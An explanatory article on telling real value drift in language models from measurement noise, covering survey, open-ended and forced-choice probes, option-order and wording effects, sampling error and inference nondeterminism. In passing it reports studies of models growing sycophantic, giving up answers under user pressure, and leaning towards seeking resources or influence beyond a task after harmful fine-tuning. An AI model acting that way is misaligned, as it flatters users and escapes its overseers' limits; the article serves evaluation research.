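# Telling real changes in a language model's values from measurement noise

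## How the values of a language model are measured, and what counts as drift

A large language model is a neural network that writes text, much of which favors one side of an issue. When a user asks whether a country should admit more immigrants, for example, a model may argue for it, argue against it or decline to choose. Its answers lean one way often enough that researchers describe it as expressing values. Value drift is a change in those expressed values between two versions of a model, beyond what measurement error explains. Ruling out measurement error is the hardest part, because scores on value tests vary even when the model has not changed.

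Developers save a model's parameters at intervals during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. Pretraining, the first and longest phase, teaches the model to predict text. Post-training then shapes how it answers. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions with good responses and make those responses more probable. In preference optimisation, they supply pairs of responses to the same prompt and push the model towards the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rewards them, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

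Models now produce much of the data used in post-training. A round is one pass of post-training on data that the model or an earlier version of it helped to produce. Small shifts matter because they can add up over many rounds. If a model shifts by one point per round, a test that can't detect shifts smaller than three points will miss the change when evaluators compare only neighbouring checkpoints, even though the total shift after ten rounds is ten points.

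Whether shifts accumulate depends on how the model is trained. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism and trained each generation on its predecessor's outputs. Under supervised fine-tuning, the trait mostly persisted or faded. Under preference optimisation, it could grow each round when training started from the previous round's weights and favoured the newer model's outputs over the original's. Restarting from the original weights each time mostly removed the growth. Roe and colleagues compared every generation with the same early model, which makes slow accumulation detectable.

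### Three kinds of value probe

A value probe is any question or task whose answers researchers score as evidence of what a model favours. The oldest kind is the multiple-choice survey question, borrowed from research on people. The World Values Survey, for example, asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). The model's score is the number it picks, or the average over several runs. Researchers can compare this score with human answers. The survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). The questions need some adapting for models. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) dropped items on income, health and personal experience, leaving 143 prompts, and changed phrases such as "your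 life" to "human life" so that models would refuse less often.

An open question lets the model answer in its own words, and a grader (a person or another model) turns the text into a score. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ask successive checkpoints questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model writes five answers to each question. GPT-4o then gives each answer a probability of supporting immigration, staying neutral or opposing it. For example, a reply that begins "Yes, we should" might get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The checkpoint's score is these three probabilities averaged over the five answers, and then over the 50 questions on the topic.

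A forced choice sets two outcomes against each other. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, describe two states of the world, ask which one the model would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as a reply. One option might be that the model receives a pet parrot, the other that AIs gain the legal right to own property. The researchers ask again with the options swapped and pool the counts, so that each pair ends up with a choice probability. They then fit a utility to every outcome, treating it as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability $p_{12}$ that the model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

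$$p_{12} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the first mean is one unit higher than the second and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model picks outcome 1 about 84% of the time. The formula uses only differences between utilities, so when one outcome appears to gain value between checkpoints, the other outcomes may equally well have lost value.

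For measuring drift, a value is a tendency in a model's answers and choices. Measuring it doesn't require settling whether a model has values in the sense that a person does, and none of these procedures settles that. Bhatia and colleagues define this tendency precisely as an expected value, the average stance probability over prompts on a topic and over the answers a model would give to them. Nobody can compute that average in full because it covers more prompts than anyone will write and more answers than anyone will sample.

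A score is therefore an estimate. *How We Should Measure "Change"* (Cronbach and Furby, 1970), a paper on psychological testing, defines a person's true score at a given time as the average over all the measurements an investigator might have taken then. For a checkpoint, those possible measurements include different items on the same topic, different wordings of each item and new samples of the answers.

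### Why two checkpoints score differently

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, considers a report that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. With 1,000 answers per checkpoint, that is an increase from four misaligned answers to nine. If each of those thirteen answers were equally likely to come from either checkpoint, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 27% of the time.

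Chance error is one possible explanation for a difference in scores, and its size has to be measured. Kaplan had each model answer every question twice. An unchanged model's two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points on questions about whether the model declines resources or influence beyond what its task needs.

The model's way of answering may also have changed. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes models that endorse both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Training that strengthens this tendency to agree will raise the score on every item where agreement counts as evidence of a value, without changing what the model favours. Scores would also change if the model started picking the middle of the scale or declining to take a side.

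Kaplan's experiments show how large such effects can get. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model gave aligned answers to the self-interest questions about as often as a version trained only on correct advice; the 1.2-point gap was well within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points below that version. An evaluator who tested one checkpoint with reasoning and the next without it could therefore record a large drop even if the checkpoints were identical. Testing only with reasoning on would have missed a change that training had caused.

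The remaining explanation is that the tendency itself has changed, and only this should be called value drift. A real change should appear across wordings and answer formats, and on items where a model that holds the value would disagree with the statement. A moderate change across several formats is stronger evidence than a large change in one.

A little algebra shows why more data cannot separate all three explanations. Write the score at checkpoint $t$ as $S_t = V_t + B_t + e_t$, where $V$ is the tendency of interest, $B$ is whatever the way of answering adds, and $e$ is chance error. The difference between two checkpoints is then

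$$S_2 - S_1 = (V_2 - V_1) + (B_2 - B_1) + (e_2 - e_1)$$

Collecting a hundred times as many independent answers shrinks the typical size of $e$ tenfold but doesn't change $B$. If a more agreeable manner adds five points, a larger sample still shows those five points, with a narrower margin of error, which makes the wrong conclusion look better supported. Averaging reduces chance error only when the sample varies whatever causes that error. A thousand replicates (repeated answers to the same prompt) don't reduce the error that comes from having chosen that particular prompt.

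A constant bias is harmless because $B_1$ and $B_2$ cancel. Kaplan relies on this to argue that an imperfect grader can still detect drift if its blind spots stay the same and at least part of the change falls outside them. The general condition is measurement invariance, which means that scores relate to values in the same way at both checkpoints. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that researchers may need to establish it before they read score differences between model versions as differences in the thing measured.

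Cronbach and Furby raised the same problem about tests of people. On the first trials of a motor-skills task, scores depend partly on how quickly someone grasps the instructions, but physical coordination matters more on later trials, so the same test comes to measure something different. A very similar problem arises early in post-training. Bhatia and colleagues append "Response:" to the prompts they give to base models, which have had no post-training, to get them to follow the instruction. Part of what changes in the first steps of post-training may be the model's ability to produce text in the form of an answer.

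### This checkpoint or this recipe

The claim that checkpoint B is less cautious than checkpoint A needs different evidence from the claim that a training recipe makes models less cautious. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish conclusions about an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. To make conclusions about the procedure possible, they trained BERT, an early language model, 25 times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of training data.

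Two checkpoints are fixed files, so testing them with more items, wordings and replicates will show whether they differ on a probe, to whatever precision is needed. A claim about the training recipe requires training again with a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, because asking one trained model more questions still samples only one run. For this reason, the statistical method of Sellam and colleagues resamples the seeds as well as the test items when it calculates the uncertainty of a result.

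Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on ordinary instruction data, five times per recipe, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced a score of 0.73 with one random seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning still raised the score well above that of the original model in every combination they tried, which supports the claim that it weakens safety. But a single run of each recipe would not be enough to show that one is five percentage points worse than another.

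Roe and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning runs in which a trait had grown, using new seeds but the same starting model and settings. Superstitious optimism grew again in none of ten repeats, and sycophancy in five of ten. When they also retrained the starting model, the growth did not recur. The original models had moved by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, a threshold the researchers chose to stay above their grader's noise. The drift in those checkpoints was therefore probably real, even though the training recipe did not reliably cause it.

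*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that reporting one score for recipe A and another for recipe B assumes that a second run of A would give the same score as the first. Comparisons across several seeds would test this assumption, but they are rare, and fine-tuning large models is expensive, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). A developer needs these comparisons to decide whether to use the recipe for the next round, but not to decide whether to release a checkpoint, since users will get that exact file.

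### Good enough to rank, too coarse to track

Reliability is the consistency of scores when nothing relevant has changed. Lin's review distinguishes stability across repeats of the same test, agreement between differently worded versions of it, and consistency among items meant to measure the same thing. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the value in question.

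A probe can be reliable without being valid. In Lin's example, a clinical thermometer in boiling water steadily reads its own maximum. Evaluators can make a language model's answers similarly stable by turning off the randomness in its sampling, but they may then be measuring the model in a state unlike ordinary use. Checking test results against the model's behaviour elsewhere gives stronger evidence of validity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares test scores with what models do in realistic tasks. *GYROval* (2026) reports that consistency among items, which researchers often cite as a sign of stable dispositions, weakens on everyday queries.

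Psychologists express reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences, so it depends on who takes the test. For example, a probe might have a chance error of 3 points (one standard deviation) and be given to many models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15. Its reliability is $225/(225+9)$, or 0.96, which is excellent for ranking the models. If the same probe is used to follow each model from one checkpoint to the next, it is just as precise, but the true differences are smaller, with a standard deviation of perhaps 2 points. Both measurements contribute error, so the error variance of the difference doubles to 18. The reliability of the change scores is then $4/(4+18)$, about 0.18.

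Real benchmarks show the same pattern. ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, separates models well, but *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that small models' accuracy on it varied by 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of training.

Cronbach and Furby concluded that change scores for individuals are rarely useful. These scores have low reliability, and they include the errors of the first measurement, so someone who scored low by bad luck will tend to "improve". Model evaluators have the same problem when they follow up whichever result looked most alarming. In a preliminary run, Kaplan saw a drop of about 18 points on self-interest, one of the dimensions that had moved most clearly. He wrote new questions before measuring it again, and the drop was then 12 points.

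Later psychometricians thought this verdict was too harsh. In 1996 Williams and Zimmerman showed, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, that the most pessimistic textbook figures for the reliability of gain scores assume equal spread and equal reliability before and after treatment, which tends to be untrue when a treatment works. A more basic reply, which matters more for language models, is that gain scores can be too unreliable to show who changed more than whom and still show that the group changed on average. If every person in a group gains exactly five points, the true changes do not vary, so the reliability of the gain scores is zero, yet the average gain may be clear. *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989) discusses this oddity and adds that the reliability of the before and after measurements still affects the power of the test. Cronbach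 and Furby themselves accepted that a study of one group needs only the difference between the two means.

Tracking one model is closer to that case than to ranking. The evaluator wants to know whether the average over items has moved, so the relevant figure is the standard error of the change, in points, compared with the smallest change worth detecting. A reliability coefficient from a comparison of many models cannot replace it, and neither can a standard error from another model. With the same 30 self-interest questions in six wordings each, Kaplan's design could detect a shift of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, but only a shift of nearly 11 points or more in one comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more.

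## How wording, option order and answer format move the scores

Evaluators choose how to word a question, which option to put first, whether to label the options with letters or numbers, and whether to request a number, a phrase or a paragraph in reply. Without changing the question's meaning, these choices can shift a model's answer, sometimes by far more than the few points of drift that evaluators hope to detect.

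### Pulls towards a position, a label or a word

An option-order effect is a change in the chosen answer that comes only from the position or labels of the options. For example, a survey might ask how important religion is in life and offer four options, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). A model that has no settled answer but a habit of replying "2" would pick "rather important". If the evaluator reverses the scale, so that 1 means "not at all important", the same habit produces "not very important". On a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 1 (very important), the model's score falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

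Reversing the scale doesn't show whether the model favours the digit or the place, because 2 always stands on the second line. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, changed label and position separately. Their material included 1,613 scenarios, each offering two actions that express conflicting values. After they switched the texts of the two options, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, picked its original action in only 36% of cases. A model that goes by content alone would do so every time, and one that answers at random would do so half the time, so many answers must have stayed in the same position while the text moved. Replacing letters with numbers, or the reverse, left about 87% of answers unchanged. The model's preference was therefore mostly for a position, the second.

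With yes/no questions, it is harder to separate a model's values from a tendency to favor one answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma includes a course of action that does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Some prompts ask whether the model approves of that course and others ask whether it opposes it, so a consistent model that answers "yes" to one should answer "no" to the other. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and $p_-$ the probability that it does so when "no" is. For a consistent model, $b = p_+ - p_-$ is zero.

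Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a $b$ of −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first, which is close to answering "no" whatever the question. To find the cause, Huang repeated the test with "no" listed first and combined the two results:

$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

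Adding the $b$ values from the two option orders isolates the bias towards a word, which is the same in both orders, and subtracting them isolates the bias towards a position, which changes sign when the order is reversed. Sonnet 4.5 had a word effect of −0.70, towards "no", and a position effect of −0.21, towards the last option, so its $b$ was still −0.49 when "no" was listed first.

GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off looked nearly consistent on the same test, with a $b$ of −0.08. But when Huang labelled the options A and B, Luna favoured whichever option affirmed the question, with an effect of 0.42. Flipping a yes/no question can't isolate this tendency, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmation, and an aversion to the word can hide a tendency to affirm. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one effect of this kind. Huang reports about a dozen estimates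 for each combination and doesn't correct for multiple comparisons, so a few of the small effects may be due to chance, but effects of 0.42 and 0.70 are much too large to explain that way.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer even when the options stay in the same order. The model's probabilities for the next word depend on the whole prompt, so any rewording changes them slightly, which is enough to change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Du and colleagues also asked their models to rate, on a six-point scale, how much they resembled each of 40 people described in short portraits. Mistral-7B gave the same rating in all ten repeats of every question, so an evaluator who estimated the error only by repeating the questions would have put it at zero. After small changes to the prompts, the model kept its original rating only 20.5% of the time, little more than the 17% expected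 from picking among six options at random.

### Numbers, phrases and free text

Researchers also have to choose how to read a model's answer. The method that takes the least compute uses the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels ("A", "B" and so on) as its next token, where a token is a word or word fragment. A second method calculates the perplexity of each complete answer, such as "A. Strongly agree". Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model, per token. A third method has the model write a reply, usually several times, and counts how often it names each option.

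In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared the three methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, using open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They tried three prompt styles: a plain instruction, a reply already begun with "Certainly! I would select option", and a prompt with a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the options and replaced the letters with other labels. For each change, they recorded how often the most probable answer switched and how far the probability distribution over the options moved.

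None of the methods was stable, though larger models' answers changed less. The perplexity method was the most stable on average. Earlier work on factual tests had recommended free text, but it was no more stable overall than the label method when the prompt style changed. It was more stable than the label method in the Llama and Qwen models when the options changed. Averaging over the three prompt styles did not remove the effect of option order. Models that switched answers when the prompt changed also tended to switch when the options changed, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.93 depending on the method.

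Part of perplexity's advantage may be arithmetical. Shen and colleagues turn perplexities into scores by taking the inverse, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose a model gives label A a probability of 0.9 and label B a probability of 0.1, and the four tokens that follow either label are almost certain. The geometric means over five tokens are about 0.98 and 0.63, which become 0.61 and 0.39 when scaled to sum to 1. If a new prompt completely reversed the model's preference, the label score would move by 0.8 but the perplexity score by only 0.22. The perplexity score would shrink a real change in values by just as much. As an extreme case, Shen and colleagues describe a method that always gives every option the same probability, which would be perfectly robust but carry no information. Flattening doesn't explain all of perplexity's advantage, because the perplexity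 method also kept the same top answer more often in three of the models, and flattening doesn't change the ranking of the options in an example like this one.

Scores can depend heavily on which answer tokens an evaluator reads. "A" with a space before it and "A" without one are different tokens, and some models put more probability on the version with the space. Reading one set of tokens instead of the other could switch more than half of the top answers. If fine-tuning made a model more or less likely to write that space, an evaluator who read only one version could mistake the difference for a change in values.

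Graded ratings seem steadier than yes/no answers. Huang asked the models to rate each course of action and its alternative separately, on scales of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, varying the wording and swapping the ends of the scale. He then subtracted one rating from the other to get a score between −1 and 1. This score typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent versions of the same dilemma, while the effects on yes/no answers reached 0.91. The ratings largely agreed with the models' free-text decisions, which another model classified, with a median correlation of 0.87.

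Even a stable score may be a poor guide to what a model does. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to write everyday scenarios for each survey question, with two actions that express opposite values. In a scenario for the question about the importance of family, a character's spouse suggests taking in elderly parents, and the character either prepares a room or looks for a care facility nearby. The models rated each action, and the researchers compared these ratings with the models' survey answers. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3, though two Qwen models reached about 0.4 with free text. Random error weakens any correlation, though Shen and colleagues averaged over formats to reduce that error. The scenarios are also debatable, since someone who cares a great deal about family could choose the care facility. Even so, a shift in survey answers between two checkpoints is weak evidence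 that the model's choices have shifted too.

### Format changes against differences between countries

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) judged the size of format effects by comparing them with differences between countries. The researchers took 180 questions with four-point scales from a collection of international surveys, all with human answers from the same 15 countries. They put these questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reduced sampling randomness as far as the settings allowed and averaged three runs, so it should have had little effect on the results.

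One change reversed the scale, as in the example about religion. The other varied whether the model had to reply with only the number of its option or with the option's exact text. Khan and colleagues converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the averages under each format. On that 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114.

All five models changed their answers significantly, and the shifts in their averages often exceeded 0.114. That threshold is about a third of one step (0.33) on a four-point scale. A model would reach it if 62 of the 180 answers moved one step in the same direction and the rest stayed the same. The true shifts may be larger than reported because the printed formula weights each average by its share of the answers, which halves the difference between two groups of equal size.

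The comparison with countries needs some care because national averages hide most of the disagreement among people, so 0.114 is a small amount of human variation. People's answers also depend on a survey's format, and Khan and colleagues did not give people the reversed scales. For drift, the human benchmark matters less than the size of the change an evaluator wants to find. On a 100-point scale, 0.114 is about 11 points, nearly four times the 3-point shift that Kaplan's design could detect in Qwen. Reversing a scale between two checkpoints could easily hide or imitate a shift of that size. Khan and colleagues also found format effects in simulated hiring decisions and in comparisons that allow a neutral answer.

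### Stable averages, unstable answers

Earlier work was more reassuring. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys and compared the models' distributions over the answer options with those of 60 groups of Americans. They found, for example, that models tuned on human feedback resembled liberal, educated and wealthy respondents more than untuned models did. Their overall findings held when they repeated the analysis with other prompt templates and with the options reordered.

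In the same year, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. When they averaged each model's answers over all orders of the options, the answers moved towards an even spread. This would be expected if position drives most of the choices, because each option appears in the favoured place equally often across all orders. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that large models were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, more so on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia.

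These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies measure different quantities. For example, a model might have no view on two economic policy items but pick the first option 70% of the time. The first option supports redistribution in item 1 and opposes it in item 2. The table gives the probability that the model picks the option that supports redistribution.

| | Original order | Reversed order |
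|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Item 2 | 30% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The more likely answer flips on both items, but the average stays the same. The model would therefore look completely unstable if a researcher counted changed answers, even though comparing averages would show no problem.

With many items, shifts in random directions cancel almost as well. If reversing the options moves each answer by 20 points, up or down at random, the average over 1,498 questions will typically move by only about half a point. But if both items in the table had listed the supporting option first, reversing the options would have dropped the average from 70% to 30%, and adding more items of the same kind would not have reduced the drop. This is probably one reason Khan and colleagues found such large shifts in averages. They arranged all their scales to run in the same direction before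 reversing them, so a preference for low numbers would push every question the same way.

Rankings of models are even less sensitive to format. A new template that lowers every model's score by five points leaves the order unchanged, and one that shifts one model's score by three points more than another's won't reverse a fifteen-point gap between them. Comparisons between models, like those of Santurkar and colleagues, can therefore be robust to format even when the same questions are too coarse to track one model through training.

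### How order effects change during training

If a format effect stayed the same throughout training, evaluators could largely ignore it when comparing checkpoints. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on whether it does. Huang and Cai studied sycophancy, here a model's tendency to give up its answer when a user disagrees, in 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. Each of their 240 main items is a short moral account. In one, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict ("wrong" or "acceptable") themselves. A simulated user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. They ran every item with the two verdicts listed in both orders.

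After the neutral remark, reversing the order of the two words barely changed the average probability of "wrong" in most released models. The change varied between accounts, with a median standard deviation of 0.10 across models. In the Instruct version of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, the average changed by 0.12 and the standard deviation was 0.56. So for many accounts, that model's verdict depended largely on the order of the words, and reversing them made "wrong" more likely for some and less likely for others.

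During the training that produced that version, the standard deviation rose from 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.50 after preference optimisation. If an evaluator had compared those two checkpoints using only one order, half of each account's order effect would have ended up in its score, an error of about 0.16 at the first checkpoint and 0.25 at the second. If the two errors were unrelated, the measured change for a single account would be off by about 0.29, the square root of the sum of their squares. The average change over all 240 accounts would be off by only about 0.02, apart from any bias that the accounts share. The evaluator could therefore track the average but could not tell which accounts had changed.

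Huang and Cai also checked whether they could reproduce their main result, a map of how much pressure changes each account's verdict. They correlated the maps from the two orders and converted the correlation $r$ into a reliability for their average, $2r/(1+r)$, where 1 means perfect agreement. From supervised fine-tuning to the released Instruct model, this reliability stayed between 0.57 and 0.71, even though the order effects on the verdicts grew. The map records the difference between answers with and without pressure, and both come from prompts with the same order, so much of the order effect cancels.

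Checking the wording alone would not have revealed the order dependence in the released version of Apertus v1 8B, another open model. Maps from two wordings of the user's opinion agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.98, but the reliability of maps from the two orders was only 0.09. The order dependence first appeared during pretraining, well before the stage at which it grew in OLMo-3.

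### When a format effect cancels between checkpoints

The same kind of subtraction can remove format effects from a comparison between checkpoints. These effects belong to the term $B$ introduced earlier, so they cancel only if they are the same at both checkpoints. Suppose the supporting option always comes first, and a preference for first options adds 20 points to a model's measured support for immigration. If the preference is equally strong at both checkpoints, the difference between the scores shows the true change, even though both scores are 20 points too high. If training weakens the preference until it adds only 5 points, measured support falls by 15 points even if the model's values haven't changed. Using different formats for the two checkpoints also prevents this cancellation, because even a constant preference then affects the two scores differently.

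Evaluators cannot assume that wording and order effects stay constant between versions of a model. In the OLMo-3 results, order effects grew during a single stage of post-training. Moore and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were less consistent than their base versions, and that their consistency varied more from topic to topic. Averaging over a fixed set of wordings and both option orders reduces the risk of mistaking these shifts for changes in values, but it does not remove an effect that all the wordings share.

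Even a constant format effect can hide a change in probabilities, because they cannot go above 1 or below 0. A format effect often behaves more like a constant addition to the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability of its alternative) than to the probability itself. Suppose training moves the log-odds of "support" from 0 to 1, which raises its probability from 50% to 73%. If "support" is listed first, and a preference for the first option adds 2 to the log-odds at both checkpoints, the probabilities become 88% and 95%. The measured rise is then 7 points instead of 23.

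In Huang and Cai's data, the reliability of OLMo-3 7B Instruct's pressure map across the two orders depended heavily on the scale. It was 0.71 in log-odds and −0.01 in probabilities. Evaluators who have access to the probabilities can therefore compare checkpoints on both scales. If a checkpoint gives nearly the same answer to every item in one order, they should try the other order before concluding that its values have stopped changing.

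## Noise from sampling, grading and the training run

Scores still vary by chance when every checkpoint gets the same prompts in the same format. A model picks its words partly at random, so a second set of answers would score a little differently. Graders also misread some answers, and the same training recipe could have produced a different checkpoint. Sampling more answers from each checkpoint reduces the sampling error, but it doesn't reduce the errors a grader makes on a new style of answer or the chance differences between training runs.

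### Sampling error

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens more strongly. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

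Suppose a checkpoint supports a policy in a share $p$ of its answers to an item, and a supporting answer scores 1 and any other answer 0. The score differs from its mean by $1-p$ with probability $p$, and by $p$ with probability $1-p$, so its variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The average of $K$ independent replicates has a variance of $p(1-p)/K$. If $N$ items all have the same $p$, averaging over them divides the variance by $N$ as well, and the standard error of the checkpoint's score is

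$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{NK}}$$

With 50 items, $p = 0.5$ and five replicates, this standard error is about 0.032. Subtracting one checkpoint's score from another's adds the two variances, so the standard error of the difference is 0.045. The scores of two identical checkpoints would differ about one time in twenty by more than 0.088, or nearly nine points on a 100-point scale.

Bhatia and colleagues use a design of this size, except that their grader gives each answer a probability of support instead of a 0 or a 1. That can only lower the sampling error, because a score between 0 and 1 with mean $p$ never has a variance above $p(1-p)$. The error is also smaller when a model answers each item consistently. If it supports the policy 95% of the time on half the items and 5% of the time on the rest, its average is still 0.5, but the standard error is only 0.014. Using the overall average in the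 formula would more than double that standard error, so evaluators should estimate the variance within each item and then average those variances.

Another common method is to run the whole test several times and take the standard deviation of the run averages, but this wastes most of the information. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows this with a simulation of 100 yes/no questions, each answered five times. The estimate from run averages had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the spread of answers within each question, because it used only five numbers instead of 100 separate estimates of the spread.

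All these formulas assume independent answers, which usually requires a fresh conversation for each one. Jindřich Libovický, in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put all 143 survey questions to a model in a single conversation, so an early answer could influence the later ones. If the $N$ answers within a conversation have an average correlation of $r$, the variance of their average score is $1+(N-1)r$ times the formula's value. With 143 questions and a correlation of 0.05, the standard error is 2.8 times as large as the formula gives. Libovický avoids this mistake by treating each conversation as one respondent. Lin lists treating dependent outputs as independent among the common failures of psychological research on language models.

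### What temperature zero hides

Setting the temperature to 0 hides the model's uncertainty, because repeated answers usually match and the estimated sampling variance is near zero. Suppose a model answers A or B, and training lowers its probability of A from 51% to 49%. With greedy decoding, the answer switches from A to B. If training instead lowers the probability from 95% to 55%, a much larger change, the answer stays A.

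Wang separates the variance into two parts: differences between questions and differences between answers to the same question. For scores of 0 and 1, the two parts always add up to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the overall share of supporting answers. If a model is almost evenly split on each of 50 questions, leaning slightly towards support on half of them and slightly against on the rest, then at temperature 1 nearly all of the total variance of 0.25 lies between answers to the same question. Under greedy decoding, 25 questions always score 1 and 25 always score 0, so the whole 0.25 lies between questions. Wang measured a milder version of this shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Differences between questions dominated at temperature 0.2 and differences between answers dominated at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the noise harder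 to reduce, because averaging repeated answers reduces only the variance within each question, and the variance between questions can be reduced only by adding new ones.

Greedy decoding can also shift the average. Suppose a model is asked whether it supports a policy, and 40% of its sampled replies start with "Yes", 30% with "No" and 30% with "I don't think so". The model opposes the policy in 60% of its sampled replies, but its greedy reply always starts with "Yes" because the opposing replies are split between two openings.

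Libovický measured how much this matters by giving the World Values Survey items to four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking for either a bare number or reasoning followed by a number. Each model answered each version once with greedy decoding and many times with sampling at temperature 0.7. He put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared difference between the model's answer and the average American's over all the questions.

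Greedy answers were further from the American averages than sampled answers in all eight combinations of model and prompt. The difference was tiny for EuroLLM with reasoning (0.130 greedy, 0.125 sampled) and large for Mistral with reasoning (0.188 greedy, 0.022 sampled). On the same measure, the US and UK populations differ by 0.009, and the German and Iranian populations by 0.069. Mistral therefore looked about as close to Americans as another Western country when its answers were sampled, but much further from them than Iran is from Germany when the same weights were decoded greedily.

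Some of this gap may come from averaging. Averages over many sampled answers and national averages are both less extreme than single answers, so they are closer together whatever the model's values are. Whatever the cause of the gap, an evaluator who switches decoding methods between checkpoints can create an apparent shift larger than most of the differences between countries. Libovický also found that Llama 3 needed about 100 sampled conversations before the measure settled to within 0.005 of its final value, while most of the earlier studies he reviewed had used between one and ten.

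### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

The same prompt can produce different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* starts its explanation with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

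A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which it adds numbers depends partly on the batch size. Running the same batch twice gives identical results. But the batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic changes the last digits of a calculation. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on different preceding text.

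Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were identical.

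SGLang, a program for serving language models, runs about 34% slower on average in its repeatable mode, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). That mode also accepts a random seed for each request, so evaluators can reproduce sampled answers as well as greedy ones. But a reproducible answer is still only one sample from the model's possible answers. Reusing the seed doesn't cancel the noise between checkpoints either, because, as Wang points out, a fixed seed removes variation only for exactly the same model.

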